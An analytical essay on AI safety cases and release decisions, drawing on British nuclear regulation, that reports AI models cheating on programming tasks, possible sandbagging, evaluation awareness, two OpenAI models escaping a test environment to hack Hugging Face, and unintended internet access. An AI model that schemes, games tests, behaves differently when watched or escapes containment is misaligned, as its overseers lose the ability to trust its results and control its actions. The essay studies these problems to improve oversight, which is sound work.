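A company that develops AI models usually decides for itself whether gaps in its safety case can wait. In Britain, by contrast, a company cannot build a reactor until the nuclear regulator agrees that any remaining gaps can wait. Outside reviewers have begun to check some AI developers' safety arguments, often after release. In June 2026, a US government order led one company to withdraw two models.

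### What developers write

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) ties a frontier AI safety case, which covers one of the most capable AI models, to a particular setting. A case for use by a company's own staff therefore does not automatically cover a release to the public.

Few developers publish a step-by-step safety argument. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spreads its argument over several documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which capabilities would call for stronger protection. A system card describes the tests on each new model. Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published risk reports, which assess the overall risk from all its deployed models based on their capabilities, the ways they might cause harm and the safeguards.

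Anthropic promises less in its Responsible Scaling Policy than it once did. In the first version, from 2023, it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety once its models reach certain capabilities. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for some risks, but does not promise to meet it if competitors don't. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. The person who led the rewrite acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had understood the old policy as a promise to pause unilaterally,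 and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

### Arguments that a model is not capable enough

The simplest safety argument is that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. A developer who makes this "inability argument" does not have to show that the model would behave well if it had the ability.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument about "scheming" for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model schemes when it covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these, which would rule out such harm if both are required.

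Barrett and five colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the case. They doubted that severe harm requires so much stealth. In 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In each case, a single bad change got past the ordinary checks without anyone hiding it. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both were accidents, but they count against Google DeepMind's premise that people under normal oversight cannot do severe damage.

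The reviewers also thought the tests supported a narrower conclusion than Google DeepMind drew. They saw moderate evidence that Gemini could not reliably do the particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use. A model may fail a test because it lacks tools or memory that it would have once deployed. It may also perform badly on purpose, known as "sandbagging", which the company had not ruled out.

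Google DeepMind named several weaknesses in its own safety case and judged that the case would still hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risk from these weaknesses or explain why that risk was acceptable. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on Gemini's release or had written it only as research, so it is unclear whether anyone formally accepted the weaknesses.

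Inability arguments weaken as models improve. Developers want models to have some of the abilities in question, since a model that understands its situation is more useful. Failure on a hard task is also only useful as evidence that a model lacks an ability while the model still fails. Once it passes nearly every task, the developer has to build harder ones or rely on judgement.

### Precautions when a developer is unsure

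Anthropic has sometimes taken precautions before it was sure it needed them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" protections, which include tighter security and filters to stop the model from helping anyone make biological weapons. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but could no longer rule that out.

A similar problem arose over AI research. Anthropic's policy at the time required a written case about the risks of misaligned goals once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. It therefore published a sabotage risk report anyway, as it had promised when it released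 the previous model.

This went further than the company's first attempt, a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic completed in October 2025, months after releasing the model. Anthropic (2025) described the pilot report as not "load-bearing", meaning that nothing in the company's policy depended on it.

### What reviewers disputed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 covered harmful actions the model might take on its own, such as putting hidden weaknesses into code or poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic concluded that the risk that such actions would contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

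METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the report with access to the passages Anthropic had withheld from the public. It graded each issue by its effect on the conclusion. A "significant" issue created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without changing the overall conclusion, and a "critical" one would probably have changed it. METR raised no critical issues. The table shows its judgement of the four main claims, taken from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

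| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Yes |
| Tests found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Yes |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Yes |

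METR doubted the third claim partly because of "evaluation awareness", in which a model detects that it is being tested. If a model can recognise that a scenario is artificial, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the tests had not caught. On one set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of runs.

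The evidence for inability was also thin. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. It may also have corrected a misunderstanding, but METR did not have enough detail to tell.

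Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's comments, and by March METR had dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Other issues remained, including weak evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. METR recommended more rigorous tests and suggested extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% to nearly all of its use. The review doesn't include a deadline for these changes or a consequence if Anthropic doesn't make them.

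METR (2026) was harsher in May about a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which claimed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, and would probably have disagreed with it without other evidence. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because there had been no public reports of the model automating research in an important field. It expected Anthropic to correct the presentation. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had no further objection on that point but still found gaps in the argument.

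Both reviews therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found fault with its reasoning. They also relied partly on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. In the sabotage review, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about risk in March, but it could not have justified the release in February.

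METR's independence was also limited because Anthropic could veto publication of the sabotage review. Anthropic did not use the veto, and the only redaction reworded one minor issue. METR wants Anthropic's control over future reviews to be limited to redactions.

### A gap that no one had listed

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed the most serious known gap in its safeguards during this period. The previous report, from February, did not include it. The details below come from The Next Web's article *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

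From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended for internal use turned off the biological weapons filters on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. It also turned off the logging that would have flagged dangerous requests. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The outside companies that supplied the contractors had vetted them, but often not well enough to stop even the less capable attackers.

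So the gap began when Anthropic first applied the filters as a precaution, and it lasted eleven months. After discovering it, Anthropic had another model search the exchanges for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Employees read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

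Anthropic reported that the gap was closed. It also changed its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, because the earlier report had not considered the contractor platforms. It concluded that similar problems it did not know about were now more likely. Any list of open items has this limit, because a developer can plan only for the gaps it has found.

In its August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it was less certain after recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. In one incident that July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic still released its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with the risk rated low.

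No outside organisation reviewed the August report before Anthropic published it, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had been able to request such a review since April. Anthropic did have its model Mythos 5 check the draft against internal records, which took 24 minutes. The model criticised one section as more reassuring than the records supported. Anthropic called its criticisms fair and said that with more time it would have been worth addressing some of them in more detail, but published the report anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for disclosing so much but found several of its arguments weak. For example, Anthropic relied on its monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour, but its models had gained unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and the company noticed only when it searched its records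 after the events at OpenAI.

### Do the gaps have owners and deadlines?

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to the nuclear resolution plans is its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Anthropic says it will grade its own progress openly, but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. In April 2026 it reported achieving two of them, one of which was to write an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. The goals concern the company's safety work in general, so an outsider cannot use them to track whether each weakness in a particular model's safety argument gets fixed.

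Some gaps have led a developer to pause work and set conditions for resuming it. After problems with its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic stopped them and paused some riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains new models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that the tests had restarted with new safeguards. Some training environments would stay paused until staff had reviewed them, and others until an updated monitoring system was ready. The company also expanded its monitoring to cover most other internal use of its models as agents, which partly meets an earlier recommendation from METR. But Anthropic itself chose the conditions for resuming work, and they applied to training and testing, not to the release of a model.

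### Who can stop a release?

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice published in July 2025. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the European rules require companies to explain in a report on the model why they are going ahead with deployment. A developer therefore has to justify accepting the remaining risk, but does not have to wait for a regulator to agree. The Act also allows the European Commission to restrict or recall a model. Under the original timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026.

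American state law relies mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Neither law makes a company wait for the state's approval. President Trump issued an order the same month the RAISE Act was signed to discourage state regulation of AI. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the order directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a federal law that would override state AI laws. The order could not repeal those laws by itself.

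The federal government intervened more directly on 2 June 2026, when the White House ordered a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement (HSF Kramer, 2026). Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing or new law.

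Ten days later, the government used export controls instead. Anthropic had released one new model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had additional safeguards to block dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacked those restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes what followed:

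- On 12 June the government barred everyone who was not a US national from using either model, including foreign employees of American companies.
- Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day.
- On 26 June Anthropic said the government had allowed it to offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies.
- The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and by 1 July Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

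This episode shows that the government can stop a release in practice, but it is weak evidence of a consistent safety standard. Lawfare reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and raised the possibility that the action was an overreaction or part of a campaign against Anthropic. The government and Anthropic were already in a legal dispute over military use of the company's models.

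The letter lifting the restrictions came close to a conditional acceptance. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane noted that the letter defined no criteria for reimposing them, guaranteed no process and set no standard for other developers. Anthropic's customers therefore could not reliably judge when they might lose access again.

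OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto system of preapproval. The government reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and that it was unclear which models it covered and who had access to it. The public therefore could not check whether it tells officials how to treat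 a model with known gaps.

### Should an incomplete safety case bar release?

Safety researchers disagree about how much unfinished work a safety case can contain. They use the term "defeater" for a reason an argument might fail. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case for a company called RobotCorp, with a table listing each defeater's status and severity. One defeater is that RobotCorp might not detect when its safety and cybersecurity teams break the limits on their use of AI agents. The table lists this as open and of moderate severity, and suggests that further safeguards could solve it. The paper warns readers not to treat open defeaters as evidence that the case will fail.

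Barrett and colleagues take the stricter view that a company cannot accept the remaining risk while its safety case has "unmitigated defeaters". If they had worked more closely with Google DeepMind, they might have rejected its case early and asked for the missing information before continuing their review.

However, they would allow some doubts to remain if someone had assessed the risk, communicated it and accepted it. An open item with a severity rating, like the one in the RobotCorp table, meets part of that test. Google DeepMind's list of weaknesses did not, because it did not indicate how much risk each one left.

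It therefore matters who accepts the remaining risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in other safety-critical industries, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. An AI developer that releases its own model normally fills this role, and it also writes the safety argument and earns money from the release.

The developer may also write the standard. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. In May 2026 the company narrowed it to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, explaining that this better matched the threat it was concerned about. The August report acknowledged that Anthropic's models might significantly help relevant attackers but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well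 describe the danger better, but a developer that can redefine its threshold can also remove a gap without further safety work. Mowshowitz expects companies to redefine a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless to them, and thinks they should need much stronger reasons, especially just before a release.

Anthropic suggests in its own policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is adequate.

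## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

When EDF and AREVA received interim acceptance for the EPR in December 2011, nobody had started to build one in Britain. The regulators would not consider construction of the nuclear island until the companies had closed every issue. An AI developer usually makes a safety case for a model that already exists, and its staff may already be using it. Interim acceptance could still work for AI, but only if something else protects people while issues remain open.

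### Earlier comparisons

Safety cases came to AI partly because they had worked elsewhere. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged developers to produce and share them, and governments to consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by researchers in safety engineering and law at the University of York, argues that AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In other industries, a safety case follows a system from early design to decommissioning. AI safety cases are mostly arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and the tests are only part of the evidence. If AI developers don't adopt the method, its record in other industries is no reason to expect their safety cases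 to work.

The same objection applies to interim acceptance. The regulators could accept the EPR design on an interim basis with 31 issues open because they had spent four years examining the rest of the safety case. A developer that published a list of gaps without a comparable examination would be copying the easiest part of the process.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons, rivalry between states or international agreements, but a newer group covers how governments regulate nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Hatz found the newer works fairly optimistic about adapting existing methods to AI. Critics of the comparison point out that software is hard to monitor, AI changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies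 that a comparison can also be useful when it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) suggests that it will be hard to use traditional safety cases to provide the certainty that nuclear uses of AI require.

### Exposure while an item is open

Westinghouse left its 51 issues alone for more than two years, which put nobody in Britain at risk because Britain had no AP1000. The regulators could therefore safely leave a deadline out of the 2011 letters.

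Once a model is in use, a gap in its safeguards exposes people to risk for as long as it stays open. Anthropic's biological weapons filters, for example, were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months. A credible plan to fix such a gap would not have protected anyone in the meantime.

The best reply is that a developer can open up access gradually. Fifty testers in an isolated environment create much less exposure than a public launch. The closer nuclear precedent is then Hinkley Point C, where NNB GenCo had to address certain findings before each milestone but kept building while other matters stayed open.

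Developers could also start earlier, by having an assessor examine the plan for a model before training begins. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends considering hazards before and during training. But engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from its design, whereas developers learn most of what a model can do by training and testing it. Assessing a plan would therefore answer fewer safety questions for a model than for a reactor.

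For a model already in use, each open item needs a deadline, and a developer that misses one should have to reduce access to the model again.

### What a hold point can stop

A builder can't pour a four-metre-thick concrete slab in secret, and the concrete is harmless in itself. Making it the hold point meant ONR could stop a project years before any nuclear fuel was on the site.

A hold point is much harder to enforce on internal use of an AI model. Internal use can begin while the developer is still testing, and outsiders can't see it because the model runs on computers the company controls. Some of the risks in Anthropic's sabotage reports, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, arise at this stage, so a hold point at public release would come too late to address them.

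Public release through the developer's own service is visible, and the developer can reverse it. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users within a day of the American order in June 2026. An assessor could reasonably tolerate more open items on a service that a company can switch off than on a reactor wall that it can't move. However, switching off the service doesn't undo harm or take back instructions that a user has already copied.

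Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is the closest match to pouring concrete. Both are single, identifiable acts, but a release is harder to reverse because the developer can't recall every copy. Hatz notes the argument that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel. Deferring an item makes sense only if someone can still fix it later, so a developer would have to close every safety-critical item before releasing the weights.

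### A frozen design

A model is in one way easier to freeze than a reactor design, because a developer can store the weights and check that every copy is identical. EDF and AREVA had trouble keeping even their documents consistent, and their *Resolution Plan for GI-UKEPR-CC-02* had to cover lower-category changes from a 2010 design update as well.

But the weights are only part of an AI system. Its safety also depends on filters, instructions, tools, memory and monitoring, all of which a developer can change overnight. A setting caused Anthropic's filters to fail on the contractor platforms, so an accepted "design" would have to include every platform's settings.

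Retraining raises a harder problem. In its guide on computer-based safety systems, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a company that finds a failure to correct the software, test the new version, look for similar errors elsewhere and repeat enough of the independent checks. If AI developers followed this strictly, they would repeat much of their testing after every round of training.

A developer could instead grade its changes, as Westinghouse did, and ask the assessor to agree only to the important ones. This would work well for a new filter or tool. It would be less reliable for further training, because the effects of new training on a model are much harder to trace than the effects of a changed valve on a plant.

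According to *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), joint principles from the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators call for safety documents that evolve with the AI system.

### Gaps that nobody knows how to close

The 2010 guidance allowed interim acceptance only if the requesting party could resolve every issue in good time. Inspectors could usually judge this because the proposed methods were familiar. For example, EDF and AREVA's *Resolution Plan for GI-UKEPR-SI01* covers the inspection of components for defects. ONR wanted evidence that the inspection methods could find defects smaller than the calculated limit, and suggested a margin of two. The companies could calculate which defects mattered and test their instruments against them.

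Researchers can't do the equivalent for a model's goals, because they can't calculate how large a flaw must be to be dangerous and have no test known to detect every flaw of that size. METR was uncertain whether Claude Opus 4.6 could hide dangerously flawed goals from Anthropic's tests. A developer could promise a year of research on the question, but an assessor would have little reason to expect an answer by the end of it.

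Some AI safety researchers have hoped for much stronger arguments. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* describes what such a case might have to show, such as a total risk of existential catastrophe below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. Its author doubts that companies will produce such arguments.

ONR did accept some plans that depended on research. EDF and AREVA planned to look for certain software errors with a technique that researchers were still developing, but they had other methods to use if it failed. An AI developer could do the same if it had a fallback that was adequate by itself.

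An AI developer could also claim less in its safety case. EDF and AREVA lowered the reliability they claimed for the EPR's computers and added a backup. Similarly, a developer that can't show a model's goals are safe might argue that restricted access and monitoring would prevent serious harm even if the goals were unsafe. That argument is easier to test, but it covers fewer uses of the model.

### Who can say no?

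EDF and AREVA paid ONR to assess the EPR, but this gave them little influence over the result because they couldn't hire a different nuclear regulator or prevent ONR from publishing its criticisms.

AI developers have more control over their assessors than reactor vendors do. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes safety verification as done largely by the companies or by evaluators under contract to test the final product. Independent critics can publish without a developer's permission, but they can't stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but those grades have no legal effect.

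This is the basis of an objection to AI safety cases in general. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues that a company very likely wouldn't stop if it failed to make a good case, so asking its researchers to write one would mainly encourage them to look for reasons the model is safe. The essay recommends risk reports that collect evidence on both sides, with comments from outside reviewers who have no conflict of interest.

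The essay also gives a good counterargument. Evidence about AI risk will probably be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for bad news. A lack of evidence counts in favour of release if critics have to prove danger, and against it if developers have to prove safety. The essay accepts that developers should carry the burden of proof, but doubts that a poor safety case would lead anyone to take strong action.

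The same doubt applies to interim acceptance. It is meaningful only if the assessor could have refused, as the British regulators could under their 2010 guidance. Generic design assessment was voluntary, so an AI scheme could be too, as long as the developer needed the result for something it couldn't grant itself.

### The time available for closure

EDF and AREVA took a year to close the EPR's issues. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, followed it with Opus 4.7, and had released Fable 5 by 12 June. If a developer took a year to close the open items in one model's safety case, it might have replaced the model at least twice before it finished.

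Many gaps would remain after a model is replaced, though. The AP1000's problem with returning water to its cooling tank affected every plant of that design, and Westinghouse's solution was useful for all of them. Similarly, better monitoring would usually protect a developer's later models. A new model should therefore inherit its predecessor's open items until the developer shows that each one is closed or no longer applies. Otherwise, a company could clear its list of open items by launching a new version.

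AI might also speed up the paperwork, as when Anthropic had a model check its August 2026 risk report. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns against relying too much on such help. Starting from a principle of British nuclear safety, he argues that the people who accept a risk must understand it well enough to take responsibility for the decision. Automated tools can produce a coherent document that none of these people understand, and reviewers may mistake its fluency for their own understanding.

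### What a clean test result is worth

Developers often support a safety claim by reporting that a model gave no harmful answers in testing. The formula behind the EPR's 50,000 software tests can show how strongly such a result supports the claim.

AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model refuses them all, testers can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than 1 in 174 such requests. Over a million such requests, that limit would still allow about 5,700 harmful answers. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, testers would need nearly 30,000 refusals in a row. The largest of the eight public test sets in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts.

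The formula suits a reactor's protection system well. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, point out that such a system normally resets after each shutdown, so one test does not affect the next. Testers also know the right response, because each simulated fault should shut the reactor down.

ONR's guide restricts statistical testing to systems that respond to separate demands, and requires every test to start from an identical state. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh fits these conditions fairly well, although people may disagree about which answers are harmful. An agent that works for days and remembers what it has done fits them less well.

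**Attackers.** The formula assumes that the tests contain each kind of demand in the same proportion as real use. The way a pipe bursts doesn't depend on what the software handles worst, but an attacker looks for the requests that a model handles worst and repeats them, so those requests can be more common in real use than in the tests.

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 failure-free tests spread over five kinds of demand, one of which received only six tests. The table shows the highest failure rate consistent with the tests, at 95% confidence, as this rarely tested kind becomes more common in real use. The last row extends their method to an attacker who sends only that kind of demand.

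| Share of real demands that are of the rarely tested kind | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 0.2%, the same as in testing | 0.1% |
| 10.2% | 4% |
| 100% | 39% |

The software is the same in every row. Testers can protect themselves by testing rare demands more often. In this example, 300 extra tests of each kind would keep the limit at 0.1%, as long as no kind's share rose by more than ten percentage points. But they have to know which kinds exist. If an attacker invents a new kind, the testers won't have tested it, and the formula gives no limit. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result is no evidence about real use unless there is some further reason to think the tests resemble it.

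Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, made METR doubt some of the tests of Claude Opus 4.6. It also undermines the formula, because the testers may have sampled only the model's behaviour under observation. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. It scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The study did not measure whether models behave differently when they notice a test.

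A calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 10,000 real cases, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only a tenth of the tests can then reveal the problem. Without recognition, the model would have a 1% chance of passing 46,050 tests in a row. With it, the chance is:

(1 − 0.1 × 0.0001)^46,050 ≈ 63%

If the model recognised every test and behaved well because it was being observed, it would pass them all, however many the developer ran. The results would also not be independent, because they would all have that same cause.

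Some evidence suggests that this concern is realistic. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. The paper argues that developers should narrow their safety claims once they have evidence that a model's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested.

The best way to make testing useful is to check the test itself. Kaur recommends trying it on a comparison model known to have the dangerous ability. Suppose a team of skilled attackers gets a harmful result from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed attempt by that team then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous rather than acceptable by a factor of nine. A plain list of prompts might need about 4,400 refusals to provide as much evidence, if a dangerous model complied with 1 in 1,000 prompts and an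 acceptable one with 1 in 2,000. Checking the test this way still fails if the new model hides its abilities better than the comparison model does.

### A specimen interim acceptance

In this invented example, the developer of a model called "Alder" wants to open access in four stages: a team of 50 testers, all staff, a public service, and finally downloadable weights. On 1 February 2027 the developer asks an independent assessor for interim acceptance, which would let the 50 testers start. The safety case has five open items.

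| Open item | Class | Closure test | Owner | Date | Stage it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor sees only 60% of Alder's work as an agent | Blocking | It covers 99% for two weeks and catches 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage | Head of internal security | 15 March 2027 | Use by all staff |
| Nobody has checked the weapons filters on every platform | Blocking | Every platform blocks and logs 20 banned requests, and an alarm goes off within an hour of a deliberate switch-off | Head of safeguards | 31 March 2027 | Public service |
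| The hacking tests gave Alder weaker tools than customers will have | Blocking | Outside testers repeat them with full tools. The tests expose a known dangerous model in 9 of 10 runs, and Alder stays below the agreed limit | Head of evaluations | 30 April 2027 | Public service |
| Nobody knows how often real attackers will beat the filters | Deferred | Outside reviewers study the first 30 days of attacks and find no serious help with weapons | Head of misuse response | 45 days after launch | Growth beyond 10,000 customers |
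| The developer can't show that Alder behaves as well in real use as in tests it recognises | Disqualifying | No accepted test exists | Head of alignment research | None that anyone could justify | Any acceptance of this safety case |

The blocking items correspond to GDA Issues. The developer knows how to resolve them, and the assessor needs the answers before allowing the next stage. The planted sabotage should include acts too small to do serious damage, for the same reason that ONR wanted EDF and AREVA to detect defects below the critical size. Twenty requests can show whether a filter is on, but they show little about how well it would work against a skilled attacker.

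The deferred item is like an Assessment Finding, because the evidence can't exist before launch. But with Alder, the public would bear some of the risk while the developer collected the evidence, so the specimen limits the number of customers.

The 2010 rules would not let the assessor treat the last item as interim, because the Health and Safety Executive and Environment Agency required a resolution plan with a timescale for each issue. Alder's developer has someone in charge of the problem, but no test to show it was solved and no basis for setting a date. If the safety case depends on Alder behaving just as well in real use, the assessor would have to refuse the case, even though the other four items are manageable.

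The developer could then submit a different case, dropping the claim about Alder's behaviour and arguing that, for the first three stages, monitoring and limited access would prevent serious harm even if Alder behaved badly. The assessor could consider interim acceptance of that case, with the other four items still open. Downloadable weights would be out of scope, because the developer can't monitor copies on other people's computers.

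The new case would also have a weakness, because people or other models would have to plant the sabotage, and Alder might be better at sabotage than they are. If the testers asked Alder to plant it instead, it might deliberately underperform. The assessor would therefore need evidence that the monitor could catch attackers at least as capable as Alder, and new evidence for any more capable successor.

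The acceptance would also need terms that the 2011 letters left out. If the developer missed a date, access would return to the previous stage, which for the deferred item would mean closing the public service. The open items would also apply to any successor to Alder.

### What needs a regulator, and what doesn't

An AI developer could adopt most of the paperwork now. For each of the EPR's issues, ONR published the issue, the resolution plan, the closure letter and a close-out report. The developer could publish the same four documents for each open item, leaving out details that would help attackers. It could also freeze a reference version of the system, including its settings, and keep a hazard log that records known dangers and who is dealing with them.

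Developers have already accepted some voluntary commitments of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published policies on testing for severe risks and reducing them. New laws increasingly build these policies into reporting requirements, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

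A company can give up some control by contract. It could let an outside reviewer publish its conclusions without a company veto, which Anthropic did not do for METR's sabotage review. It could also promise customers not to open the next stage until the reviewer agrees. Such a promise would bind the company only while the contract lasted and only if someone was willing to enforce it.

A company can't bind its competitors, however, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. A voluntary scheme also can't give outsiders a right to inspect internal use or stop a company that has decided to go ahead, so those powers have to come from the state.

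Before a government can impose a legal hold point, which makes a developer wait until an open item is closed, it needs assessors who can judge whether the closure test is good enough and the legal power to see the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposals for regulation on similar grounds. It argues that the proposals list obligations without saying that they must be met in sequence or what has to be in place first.
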